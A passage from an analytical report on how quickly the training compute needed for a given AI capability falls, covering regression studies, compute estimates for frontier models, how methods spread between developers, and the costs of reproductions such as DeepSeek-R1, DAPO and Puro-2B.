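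The first model to reach a score may still be a poor baseline, because it may have used more compute than it needed. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute. Scher agrees that methods did not improve tenfold in that week. OpenAI's o1, which he had to leave out, had probably reached that level earlier, perhaps with less compute than Grok 3. The baseline for the lowest thresholds is GPT-4, which scored 21.5 and so had far more compute than it needed to score 5 or 10.

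Shah therefore suggested giving one rate for catching up with Grok or Llama and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. This seems right for a follower choosing a target, because a follower saves much more compute, relative to what the rival used, when the rival wasted compute than when it was already efficient.

Shah also thought that developers were more likely to have tuned the later models to benchmarks, and that more of the test questions had ended up in training data. Scher accepted both points as limitations. They disagreed more about reasoning models and their high running costs.

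Scher compared two Alibaba models, the newer of which took less compute to train but cost more to run. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model released seven and a half months later, scored higher with 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about one-eleventh as much. But it wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, against 8.5 million for the older model. Scher estimates that the tests cost about $38 to run on the newer model and $3.40 on the older one.

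Scher doubts that this matters much for catastrophic risks, because using a model for a dangerous task is still cheap. He cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah answered that the cost of running the model does matter for the hardest commercially useful tasks. Price data support Shah. Scher calculated that the price per token for a given score fell about 82× a year, but a study that also counted how many tokens the models used found a fall of only 5× to 10×.

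### A forecast that came due

Scher and Shah each forecast how little training compute a model would need to reach a score of 65 within a year. Their starting point was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an experimental model from 29 September 2025 that scored 65.9 in Scher's data and took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher predicted about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much. Shah predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thirteenth as much, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. He added that this target would overstate what he considers real progress in methods.

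The forecasts can't be settled exactly as written. Their starting score of 66 was probably wrong, because LLMBase's *DeepSeek V3.2 Exp (Non-reasoning) vs DeepSeek V3.2 Exp (Reasoning)* gives the model 56.9, and 66 was the score of the finished V3.2, which DeepSeek released later. The scale has also changed. VentureBeat reported that version 4.0 of the index lowered the top scores from 73 to 50 or below. Artificial Analysis (2026) shifted the index further towards agentic tasks in June, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now describes version 5.0.1, with nine largely different tests.

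Other evidence suggests that both forecasts were reasonable. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks. Its *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* profile lists a score of 144, and its *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* profile lists the same score for an Alibaba model released five months later, on 25 February 2026.

The Qwen model uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token. Its training compute is uncertain without a token count, but the formula C = 6ND (compute is six times active parameters times training tokens) gives some limits. Training would reach Shah's central figure of 3 × 10²³ FLOP at about 17 trillion tokens and the top of his interval at about 56 trillion. If Alibaba used about as much compute as it had for the similarly sized Qwen3-30B-A3B, training took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That would be a fivefold fall in five months, which is already within both forecasters'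 intervals with seven months left.

The result holds even if the finished V3.2 is the right comparison. Doubleword's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* lists a score of 43 on version 4.0 for a later Qwen model, which Alibaba Cloud says also has 3 billion active parameters. When version 4.0 came out, no open-weight model, including V3.2, scored above 42.

Two models with the same index score can still perform differently on a given task. On Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, Epoch AI lists results of $1,034 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and $463 for Qwen 3.5 Flash.

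### How the estimates compare

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho also led, used a formula that shows why these estimates are so uncertain:

capability = k × log₁₀(training compute) + b

Here k is the number of points that a model gains from ten times as much compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. As an invented example, suppose new models score 8 points higher than last year's with the same compute. If k is 10, last year's models would need 10^0.8, or about 6, times as much compute to match them. If k is 6, they would need 10^1.33, or more than 21, times as much. The study estimated k from just 12 models, all from Meta's Llama families, and this estimate is the source of most of the uncertainty in its results.

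Ho's review for Epoch AI brings together these figures and another 2025 estimate, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| *Rosetta Stone*, main method | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| *Rosetta Stone*, method similar to Scher's | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Scher's forecast | 20× | 2× to 200× |
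| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The ranges are not strictly comparable, since some are confidence intervals, some are personal judgements, and the 2× to 400× range is the spread of results. The estimates also draw on many of the same models and compute figures, so they are not independent, and their agreement on "several times a year" is weaker evidence than it seems.

Ho's best guess includes post-training, and he admits that he might give a different figure on another day. He also cites a simpler comparison, in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, does much better than GPT-3, from 2020, on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although the two took about the same training compute. This works out to a 2× to 5× fall each year in the compute needed for a given capability.

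Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about 4×. He can see unpublished methods, but Byrnes suspects that he counts some gains twice. Suppose a developer buys more chips, and delays in passing data between them reduce the share of their capacity in use from 60% to 40%. If engineers then restore it to 60%, the developer could call this a 1.5× improvement in methods, but anyone who multiplies that by the growth in chips will overstate the total. Byrnes has never trained a language model and says it feels odd to correct Amodei.

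### Why the yearly rates exceed the experimental gains

Byrnes guesses that changes to the core learning methods have improved compute efficiency by less than 10× since 2018. The guess combines 2× to 3× from mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5× from five older refinements, and about 2× from newer techniques, for a total gain of around 30% a year. It could be low, because a commenter listed more than a dozen techniques in recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that the experiments never tested. But it would have to be much too low for these methods to explain a rate of 10× a year.

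Better engineering cannot make up the difference, because these estimates count operations, not chip time. The gains from better engineering also have a limit. In figures collected by the same commenter, the share of their chips' theoretical capacity that large training runs used rose only from 30% in 2019 to between 38% and 55% in 2024.

Much of the gap for Ho's 2024 estimate comes from the transformer's growing advantage in larger training runs, which can wrongly show up in a statistical model as the effect of new methods. One commenter on Byrnes's essay doubted that this had happened, because the data include models of different sizes from the same years, which should separate the two effects. But the commenter also noted that compute and date are strongly correlated in the data, which makes their effects hard to separate in practice.

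This explanation does not work for Scher's much higher figures, because his data begin in 2023, when every leading developer already used transformers. Better data probably explains part of the difference. Patel and Han's 12× saving from newer text works out to about 1.5× a year, and they used only public collections. Developers now also pay experts to write training material and generate synthetic data for particular tasks. Ho thinks data explains recent progress better than scale does, because models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

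Distillation can save even more compute, partly because of how researchers count it. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of Google's BERT model for about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. The saving is still real for a follower, because someone else paid to train the larger model. But Epoch AI notes that distillation only reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities and does not take a developer past the best model already trained. Distillation probably doesn't explain all of the progress either, because the *Rosetta Stone* study tried to exclude distilled models and still found rapid progress.

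Post-training adds another large gain, although some of it may come only once. Epoch AI earlier estimated a gain of about 10× for the first reasoning models. At Scher's threshold of 30, compute fell by only 7.4× over the whole period, so the switch to reasoning models could explain the entire drop. One commenter on his post argued that progress at higher scores would need a new idea, because models at that level already reasoned. The Qwen result from 2026 suggests that compute kept falling even among reasoning models, since the smaller Qwen model seems to have needed about a fifth of the compute of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and both are reasoning models.

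Scher's method also tends to select models whose compute has been underestimated, because it keeps only the model that used the least compute to reach each score. An early version of his analysis gave a fall of about 200× a year, largely because the figures for two models were wrong. Tuning models to benchmarks also makes the fall look faster.

Nobody has yet shown that these explanations fully account for Ho's 10× a year, and Ho himself is not convinced that they do. Patel and Han's combined gain from better recipes and better text was 1.57× a year, so distillation, post-training, unpublished improvements and benchmark effects would together have to contribute more than 6× a year. Until someone measures these parts separately, 10× a year is a plausible planning figure for a follower that can train on a stronger model's outputs and only needs to match its benchmark scores. A follower that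 has to rely on published methods and public text should probably expect closer to 2×.

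## Is the leaders' advantage compute or unpublished method?

The compute needed for a given capability has fallen faster than published methods seem to explain. Unpublished methods may account for part of the difference, and may also keep the leaders ahead. In that case, a follower that learned them could catch up quickly. But if the leaders are ahead mainly because they have more chips, learning their methods would leave most of the gap.

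Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. They then fitted one equation to all of them:

ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

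y is the model's score as a fraction, adjusted for lucky guesses. The left side is the log-odds of that score, which is 0 at 50% and rises without limit as the score nears 100%. β₀ is a constant, and the other terms separate the reasons one model scores higher than another.

| Term | What it captures |
|---|---|
| β × log₁₀(C) | Training compute, calculated as 6ND |
| δ (period effect) | Efficiency that developers in general gained since the first of three periods |
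| ν (developer effect) | A developer's usual advantage over small developers with the same compute in the same period |
| ε (model effect) | Everything else about the particular model |

The estimate for β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. That would take a model from 50% to 69%. Dividing any other effect by β gives the equivalent increase in compute, as a power of ten. For example, the effect for the last period is 0.69, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5, so shared progress had the same effect as using about 7.5 times as much compute.

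### What the regression found

The best-known result, that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, applies only to the top-scoring model in a period. Compute's share was 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, and the model effect accounted for nearly half.

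From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the log-odds rose by 2.5. Mertens and colleagues attribute 2.9 to compute, 0.7 to shared progress and 0.3 to OpenAI's advantage over Meta. They subtract 1.3 as a model effect, because GPT-4.5 scored worse than expected for its supposed compute. On these numbers, compute alone more than accounts for the improvement.

The 7.5× gain from shared progress equals about 3.5× a year between the midpoints of the first and last periods, close to Ho's 2024 estimate of 3× a year. But nearly all of that gain occurred between the first and second periods. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the ten major developers, they could not statistically distinguish shared progress from zero.

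Developers differed much more. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft and Nvidia used theirs about 61 times as efficiently. Models from the same developer also varied widely. After allowing for release period, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th. On a test of competition mathematics, the difference was 186 times, perhaps because some developers had trained specifically for mathematics.

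### How secret is the secret sauce?

The developer effect covers any lasting advantage that compute and release date don't explain. Mertens and colleagues list fine-tuning strategies, good datasets, stronger "teacher" models and excellent engineering as possible sources. A follower could learn some of these from a paper but would have to buy or build others.

The small, efficient model that the study singles out, Nvidia's Minitron 4B, was made with a public method. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) explains how the researchers cut the least important parts out of a 15-billion-parameter model and then trained what remained to imitate the original. They also released the weights.

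The study counts about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for Minitron, which covers only the retraining on 94 billion tokens. Nvidia had trained the original model on 8 trillion tokens, which took about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND formula, roughly 300 times as much. Muralidharan and colleagues report a compute saving of 1.8× for producing a whole family of three models. Much of Nvidia's apparent efficiency may therefore come from compute that the regression didn't count.

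The regression gives very imprecise estimates for the developers whose secrets would be most valuable to a follower. OpenAI's developer effect is equivalent to about 10×, but the standard error is so large that the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 0.2× to 550×. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are about as uncertain. None of the three is statistically distinguishable from a small developer in efficiency. The clear differences are mostly among companies that release open weights, because they provide most of the data.

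A developer effect is also fixed for the whole two and a half years. If a company discovered something important halfway through, part of the benefit would be counted in the model effect and look like chance.

### Did compute at the frontier really grow 5,000-fold?

According to Mertens and colleagues, the top model's training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. The starting figure, for Llama 2 70B, is well supported. Meta trained the model's 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, which works out to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

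The end point is GPT-4.5, for which OpenAI has published neither the parameter count nor the number of training tokens. The study puts its training compute at 10^27.6, or about 4 × 10²⁷, FLOP. The study's figures for large closed models come from the website LifeArchitect.ai, whose *Models Table* lists GPT-4.5 at 5.4 trillion parameters. At that size, OpenAI would have needed about 120 trillion training tokens to reach that total, eight times as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

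Hardware provides better evidence. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic then usual for training. If OpenAI used 40% of this capacity, which is typical, the run took between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even 100,000 chips running at full capacity for 165 days would have performed only 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

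A remark from OpenAI supports the lower range. In an interview quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, described the aim as "another 10x jump" after GPT-4. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a tenfold jump would give 2.1 × 10²⁶.

| Basis of the estimate for GPT-4.5 | FLOP | Multiple of Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Figure used in the regression | 4 × 10²⁷ | about 5,000× |
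| Number of chips and length of the run | 1.2 to 5.7 × 10²⁶ | 150× to 680× |
| Ten times GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 250× |
| Inferred from benchmark scores | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 76× |

The last row, also from Epoch AI, can't help here because it is based on an assumed relationship between compute and scores, which is what the regression is supposed to measure.

The real growth in compute was therefore probably a few hundredfold. With β still at 0.79, growth of 150× to 680× would add 1.7 to 2.2 to the log-odds. Compute would then account for roughly 70% to 90% of the total rise, rather than all of it.

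That result depends on β, which may be lower for large models. Mertens and colleagues estimate it at only 0.47 among the larger half of the major developers' models, in which case compute would explain 40% to 50% of the rise. Some of this drop in β could come from overestimating the compute of the biggest models, which makes extra compute look less useful than it is.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect figures and report that scaling was still the main source of progress at the frontier. But the top model then becomes DeepSeek-V3, which they enter at 10^25.8 FLOP, a figure that wrongly counts all of the model's parameters. With only the active parameters counted, training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just four times as much as Llama 2 70B. Compute then accounts for about a quarter of the rise in log-odds between the two models, and methods, data and everything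 else account for the rest.

These corrections are rough, because rerunning the regression with better compute figures would also change β and the developer effects. But the "80% to 90%" figure is still unreliable for planning, because the share that compute explains depends heavily on whether the frontier model is GPT-4.5, whose developer used an enormous cluster, or DeepSeek-V3, whose developer had 2,048 chips.

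### A better model from a smaller run

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because their data did not cover the compute these models use while answering. They note that when these models are counted, progress at the frontier appears less dependent on scale. Their sample also ends in March 2025, shortly before reasoning models became dominant.

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which beat GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. It probably took less compute to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Until late 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. In the essay's example, a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new reasoning techniques, developers could get equal performance from $20 million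 of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

So a method did advance the frontier, but OpenAI needed a lot of compute to develop it. The essay estimates that the company's spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while the final training run of its flagship model shrank. A leader with more chips can test more ideas, so some of its advantage in methods comes from having more compute.

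### When does a shared method help a follower?

Anson Ho reports in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. He argues that a more efficient method can make up for such a gap only if it helps the follower much more than it helps the leader.

Suppose the leader has 10²⁶ FLOP and the follower 10²⁵, and someone finds a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 3×. Each developer's "effective compute" is the amount it would have needed to get the same result without the method.

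| Who uses the method | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 10× |
| Both | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10× |
| Only the leader | 3 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 30× |
| Only the follower | 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3× |

If the leader has kept the method secret, learning it cuts the follower's gap from 30× to 10×. Learning more of the leader's secrets can't narrow the gap further. To close it, the follower would need a tenfold gain that the leader doesn't also get.

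This condition matters more to a follower that wants to keep pace with the leader than to one that only wants to match a particular existing model. The 3× method cuts the second follower's compute bill to a third even if the leader uses it too, though the leader may have a better model by the time the follower finishes.

Ho considers three ways a follower might gain more than the leader: inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods, and training on the outputs of the leader's model. He thinks the third helps most, perhaps narrowing the gap several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

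Ho doubts that followers can out-invent the leaders. Testing whether an idea works at scale takes compute, and the leaders also pay more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for the cost of living, DeepSeek pays about half as much. Ho also points out that OpenAI and Google, which both have plenty of compute, developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

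### How methods spread without a paper

Rivals can copy a method that the leader has not published. Researchers gossip, and they take what they know with them when they change jobs. Rivals can also work out a method from hints in public statements.

Sometimes it is enough to know that something can be done. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile. Once one developer has succeeded, others are willing to put serious effort into an approach they might have considered too risky.

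His best-documented case comes from biology. In late 2020, DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict protein shapes far better than earlier methods. Outsiders knew the general design, but not the exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. Without these details, a small academic team built RoseTTAFold within seven months, and its paper came out on the same day as DeepMind's full description. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the training compute.

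Reasoning models spread even faster. Several developers released their own within months of o1, some using much less training compute. Ho has heard a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the basic technique about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. The true delay was probably longer, since OpenAI had likely finished developing o1 some time before the announcement.

Even so, Ho does not think copying can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving meanwhile. In practice, copying takes longer because the follower has to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that what they learn from others doesn't spare them the research.

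The leaders also gain knowledge from others. They read the academic literature and can study open-weight models in detail. People have left OpenAI for Mistral, which has less compute, but many others leave universities for companies with far more compute.

Developers evidently think some of their know-how is worth protecting. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Globaia, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could accelerate other developers. The redactions suggest that job moves and gossip have not already spread everything useful, though they don't show how much compute the hidden knowledge would save a follower.

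### Why a follower might still keep up

DeepSeek is the obvious counterexample to Ho's pessimism. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes performance comparable to GPT-4o's. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, while DeepSeek used 3.3 × 10²⁴, or three to fifteen times less. GPT-4o was seven months old by then, so DeepSeek had matched an existing model rather than overtaken the frontier, but it did so despite a compute gap of about the size Ho considers too large.

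A shortage of chips may have helped, because it gave DeepSeek a reason to take risks that a richer company could avoid. DeepSeek did much of V3's training in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster and needs less memory, and reports that nobody had validated this on such a large model before. It also arranged the work so the chips kept calculating while data moved between them. Ho accepts that scarcity encourages such risks, and that a failed experiment costs a leader more when its training runs are many times larger.

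DeepSeek then published these methods, so the leaders could use them too. The same happened with GRPO, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method. *The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025) describes the year's progress as dominated by reasoning models that used GRPO and automatically checkable rewards. By Ho's condition, an invention that everyone adopts does not change the compute gap. But some inventions may help a follower more even when they are public. For instance, a way of hiding delays from slow connections between chips helps a company less if its connections are already fast.

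If two models from the same developer can differ 41-fold in how well they use compute, a follower's best model could well match a leader's mediocre one despite a tenfold gap. But part of that variation comes from specialised models and bad compute estimates, and a leader can also produce an unusually efficient model.

Ho admits that reasoning training is the hardest case for his view. Its gain of roughly 10× was about as large as the compute gap. Both sides could adopt it, which in principle should have left the gap unchanged, but the leaders couldn't immediately use it at full scale. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time, data and experimental compute to apply the new post-training to a model as large as GPT-4.5, so it used a smaller one. For a while, much of the leader's extra compute was of little use in the part of training that was improving fastest, and that part still needed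 little enough compute for a follower to do it too.

This opening may not last long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. By late 2026, Reflection AI was using more chip time for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, so a follower now needs a large cluster for that stage too.

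## What have real reproductions recovered, and what did they cost?

Regressions and small experiments can only estimate how far published methods would take a follower. Several teams have run a better test by trying to rebuild a rival's model, although most chose an old or small target. Their results are hard to compare because the teams counted different costs, and because some trained a model from scratch while others started with weights that another company had paid to train.

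### Rebuilding GPT-3 and GPT-2

OpenAI's May 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the architecture, the main training settings and the mix of training text. OpenAI kept the weights private and sold access to the model. Meta set out to build a model of the same size and ability, and released OPT-175B to researchers in May 2022. In Meta's tests, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on average across 14 language tasks when the prompts contained no worked examples, and fell somewhat behind when they contained a few.

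Meta reused no weights, so it had to pay for all of the pre-training. It ran 992 of Nvidia's A100 chips for about two months, and hardware failures forced the team to restart training by hand at least 35 times. Meta gave no price, but at $2 per chip-hour the run would have cost about $2.9 million. Most of the recipe had been public for two years by then, but a follower still needed a large cluster and engineers who could keep it running.

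GPT-2, released in 2019, has become much cheaper to reproduce, although OpenAI released only its weights and never its training text. The original training run cost $43,000. In July 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, retrained the model for about $672, using eight H100 chips for 24 hours. About a year and a half later, his nanochat project took three hours on the same hardware and cost $73. Nearly all of the ninefold saving between these two runs therefore came from better data, methods and software rather than cheaper chips.

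The two runs had slightly different goals, though. In 2024 Karpathy rebuilt GPT-2's own design, whereas nanochat uses a newer design and only has to match GPT-2's benchmark scores. A follower who cares only about the scores has more ways to save money.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI previewed o1 on 12 September 2024. It said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, and published graphs in which accuracy rose with more training and with longer thinking. It did not publish the training method, and users could see only a summary of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, about four months after the preview and six weeks after the full version of o1.

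DeepSeek built R1 on V3, so V3 is the natural baseline for the recovered share. The scores below are the ones that DeepSeek reported.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1 | o1 | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 115% |
| AIME 2024 (a harder school competition) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 | 102% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 | 75% |
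| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 | 24% |

R1 closed the whole gap in competition mathematics but only a quarter of the gap in recalling facts. This would make sense if reasoning training mainly teaches a model to use what it already knows. Models learn facts in pre-training, and DeepSeek had probably done less of that than OpenAI. V3 was also a strong baseline, because DeepSeek had already trained it on reasoning examples from an early internal version of R1.

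Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and o1 took 4 × 10²⁵. The o1 figure is speculative. It assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little compute for the reasoning training, so it is effectively an estimate for GPT-4o. Most of the R1 figure is the pre-training of its base model, V3. The tenfold difference is therefore mainly between the two base models, and we can learn almost nothing from it about how little compute DeepSeek needed to reproduce the reasoning training.

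### DeepSeek's bill

The final V3 run took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, as Josephson notes. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour:

2.788 million hours × $2 = $5.576 million

That is about 57 days of training on 2,048 chips. Pre-training accounts for $5.33 million of the total. Extending the length of text the model can read cost another $0.24 million, and post-training took 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000.

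DeepSeek published the cost of R1 in *Nature* in September 2025. R1 took another 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same price. More than two thirds of this paid for R1-Zero, an earlier version trained with reinforcement learning alone. The rest paid for R1 itself and for making its fine-tuning data. V3 and R1 together come to $5.87 million.

The V3 sum leaves out earlier research and experiments, salaries, any abandoned runs, collecting and cleaning 14.8 trillion tokens, and the computing used to generate V3's reasoning examples with the internal R1 model. A rental price spreads the cost of the chips over many users and years, but a follower that cannot rent a suitable cluster has to buy one. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 H800s cost about $61 million before networking, buildings and power.

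The $5.6 million figure became famous and drew DeepSeek into arguments over export controls. It is a fair estimate of the cost of repeating V3's final training run for a developer that already has the data, the code and a working cluster. Developing V3 cost much more, and Epoch AI considers many claims about how cheap R1 was to be overstated.

### Open copies of R1's method

DeepSeek published R1's weights and described its training method, but did not publish its training code or data. Within days, other groups tried to reproduce the method. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the graduate student Jiayi Pan, applied reinforcement learning to a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba for less than $30. The model learned to check and revise its attempts at Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The group reproduced this behaviour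 in only one game and did not come close to reproducing R1.

Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University ran a much more informative test in March 2025. DeepSeek had trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight Alibaba model, with its reinforcement learning method and reported a score of 47% on AIME 2024. Anyone could download the same base model and try to reproduce the score.

DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each problem, then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. When the ByteDance and Tsinghua team applied plain GRPO, their model reached only 30%. The base model started near zero, so the published algorithm alone recovered about 64% of DeepSeek's gain. The team suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out important details, and noted that other groups had similar trouble.

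They then added several changes, together called DAPO, and reached 50%. The last change raised the score from 42% to 50%. It discards problems for which every answer in a group is right or every answer is wrong, and samples new ones until each batch contains only useful problems. The model learns nothing from the discarded problems because none of the answers is better than average. The idea is simple once explained, but a team that doesn't know it could lose several points without knowing why.

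Open-Reasoner-Zero, also from early 2025, got a similar result from the same base model using PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, instead of GRPO. It scored 48% on AIME and slightly beat DeepSeek's result on two other tests, with about a tenth as many training steps. The amount of work in a step can vary, so the cost was not necessarily a tenth as much. The result suggests that GRPO was not essential, and that a good base model and careful training mattered more. Both groups published their code and data, so the next group would not have to rediscover the missing details.

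These groups matched DeepSeek's experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model, but not R1 itself, which scored 79.8%. Training the same base model on R1's outputs gets closer, at 72.6%.

The reproductions also started from Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had trained on up to 18 trillion tokens and released for free. For a model with 32.5 billion parameters, the formula C = 6ND gives about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3. The reproductions look cheap because their costs leave out this training, which Alibaba had already paid for.

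*Thomson*, a 2026 project on "sovereign AI", tries to turn this into a lasting strategy. It further trains a much larger Alibaba model, Qwen3.5-397B. *Thomson* argues that open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by so little that further training could close the gap, and perhaps overtake some closed models. It adds that after a few generations it hardly matters whose weights a developer began with. The first claim depends on the gap being that small. The second is doubtful for a developer that wants to be independent, because improving inherited weights does not teach a team how to pre-train a new model, which it would need to do if Alibaba stopped publishing weights.

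### Puro-2B: a small model from scratch

In *Puro-2B* (2026), Luo, Cui and colleagues at Tsinghua University describe training a model with about 2 billion parameters from scratch. They used RTX 5090 chips, which Nvidia sells for gaming computers, and wanted to match Qwen2-1.5B, a small Alibaba model from June 2024, for less than $5,090.

The training had two phases, the first on 24 chips for 10.4 days and the second on 96 chips. One version, with a second phase of 3.6 days, cost $4,370 and scored higher than Qwen2-1.5B on average across 15 benchmarks of mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge. A version trained for longer cost $6,890 and came close to Qwen2.5-1.5B, the successor to Qwen2-1.5B.

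Luo and colleagues tested where the savings came from. The model does part of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek's did, and its optimiser is a variant of Muon. In the second phase, it trains on lower-quality text first and better text later, and the final weights are an average of six saved versions. Together, the ordering and averaging made the longer run 2.4 times as cost-efficient as training on the same text in random order. The savings were measured against different baselines, so a follower can't multiply them together.

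The compute saving is smaller than the price suggests. The $4,370 version of Puro-2B was trained on 919 billion tokens, or about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP. Alibaba trained Qwen2-1.5B on about 7 trillion tokens, or roughly 6.5 × 10²² FLOP. Puro-2B therefore needed about a sixth of the compute 26 months later, which means the requirement fell by a little over 2× a year. That fits the slow rate expected for a follower that relies on published methods and public text. It may overstate the progress, because Alibaba trained its small model on far more text than is efficient, presumably to make it as good as possible at a size that is cheap to run.

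Cheap gaming chips account for much of the low price. The cost works out to about $0.31 per chip-hour, and each dollar bought roughly four times as many operations as in DeepSeek's cost calculation for V3. Gaming chips have less memory and slower connections than data-centre chips, so this advantage would probably disappear for a frontier-sized model.

The $4,370 covers only the two training phases. Luo and colleagues also ran small trial experiments to choose the data and further tests of each technique, but the hours in their cost table are too few to include either. Yanfu Investments provided the chips, and other groups had already collected, filtered and partly generated the training text. Alibaba had released only the weights of its own model, but Luo and colleagues released their data, code and weights, so a newcomer could now repeat the run without most of the trial experiments and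 tests.

### What surrounds the final run

The cases differ in almost every respect, including how much of the work someone else had done.

| Reproduction | Target | Time after target | Weights reused | Result | Price of chip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | GPT-3 | 23 months | None | About equal without examples, slightly worse with them | About $2.9 million (estimate) |
| nanochat | GPT-2 | 7 years | None | Equal on a group of benchmarks | $73 |
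| DeepSeek-R1 | o1 | 4 months | DeepSeek-V3 | 24% to 115% of the gap | $294,000, or $5.87 million with V3 |
| DAPO | DeepSeek's 32B experiment | 2 months | Qwen2.5-32B | Slightly better on AIME | Not stated |
| Puro-2B | Qwen2-1.5B | 26 months | None | Slightly better on average | $4,370 |

None of these prices includes the experiments that came before the successful run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much developers spend on that work. It uses the research compute spending that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), disclosed when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and compares it with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

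The companies did not disclose the cost of their final runs, so Denain and Wu calculated it from the estimated training compute of each released model:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × share of the peak in use) × price per chip-hour

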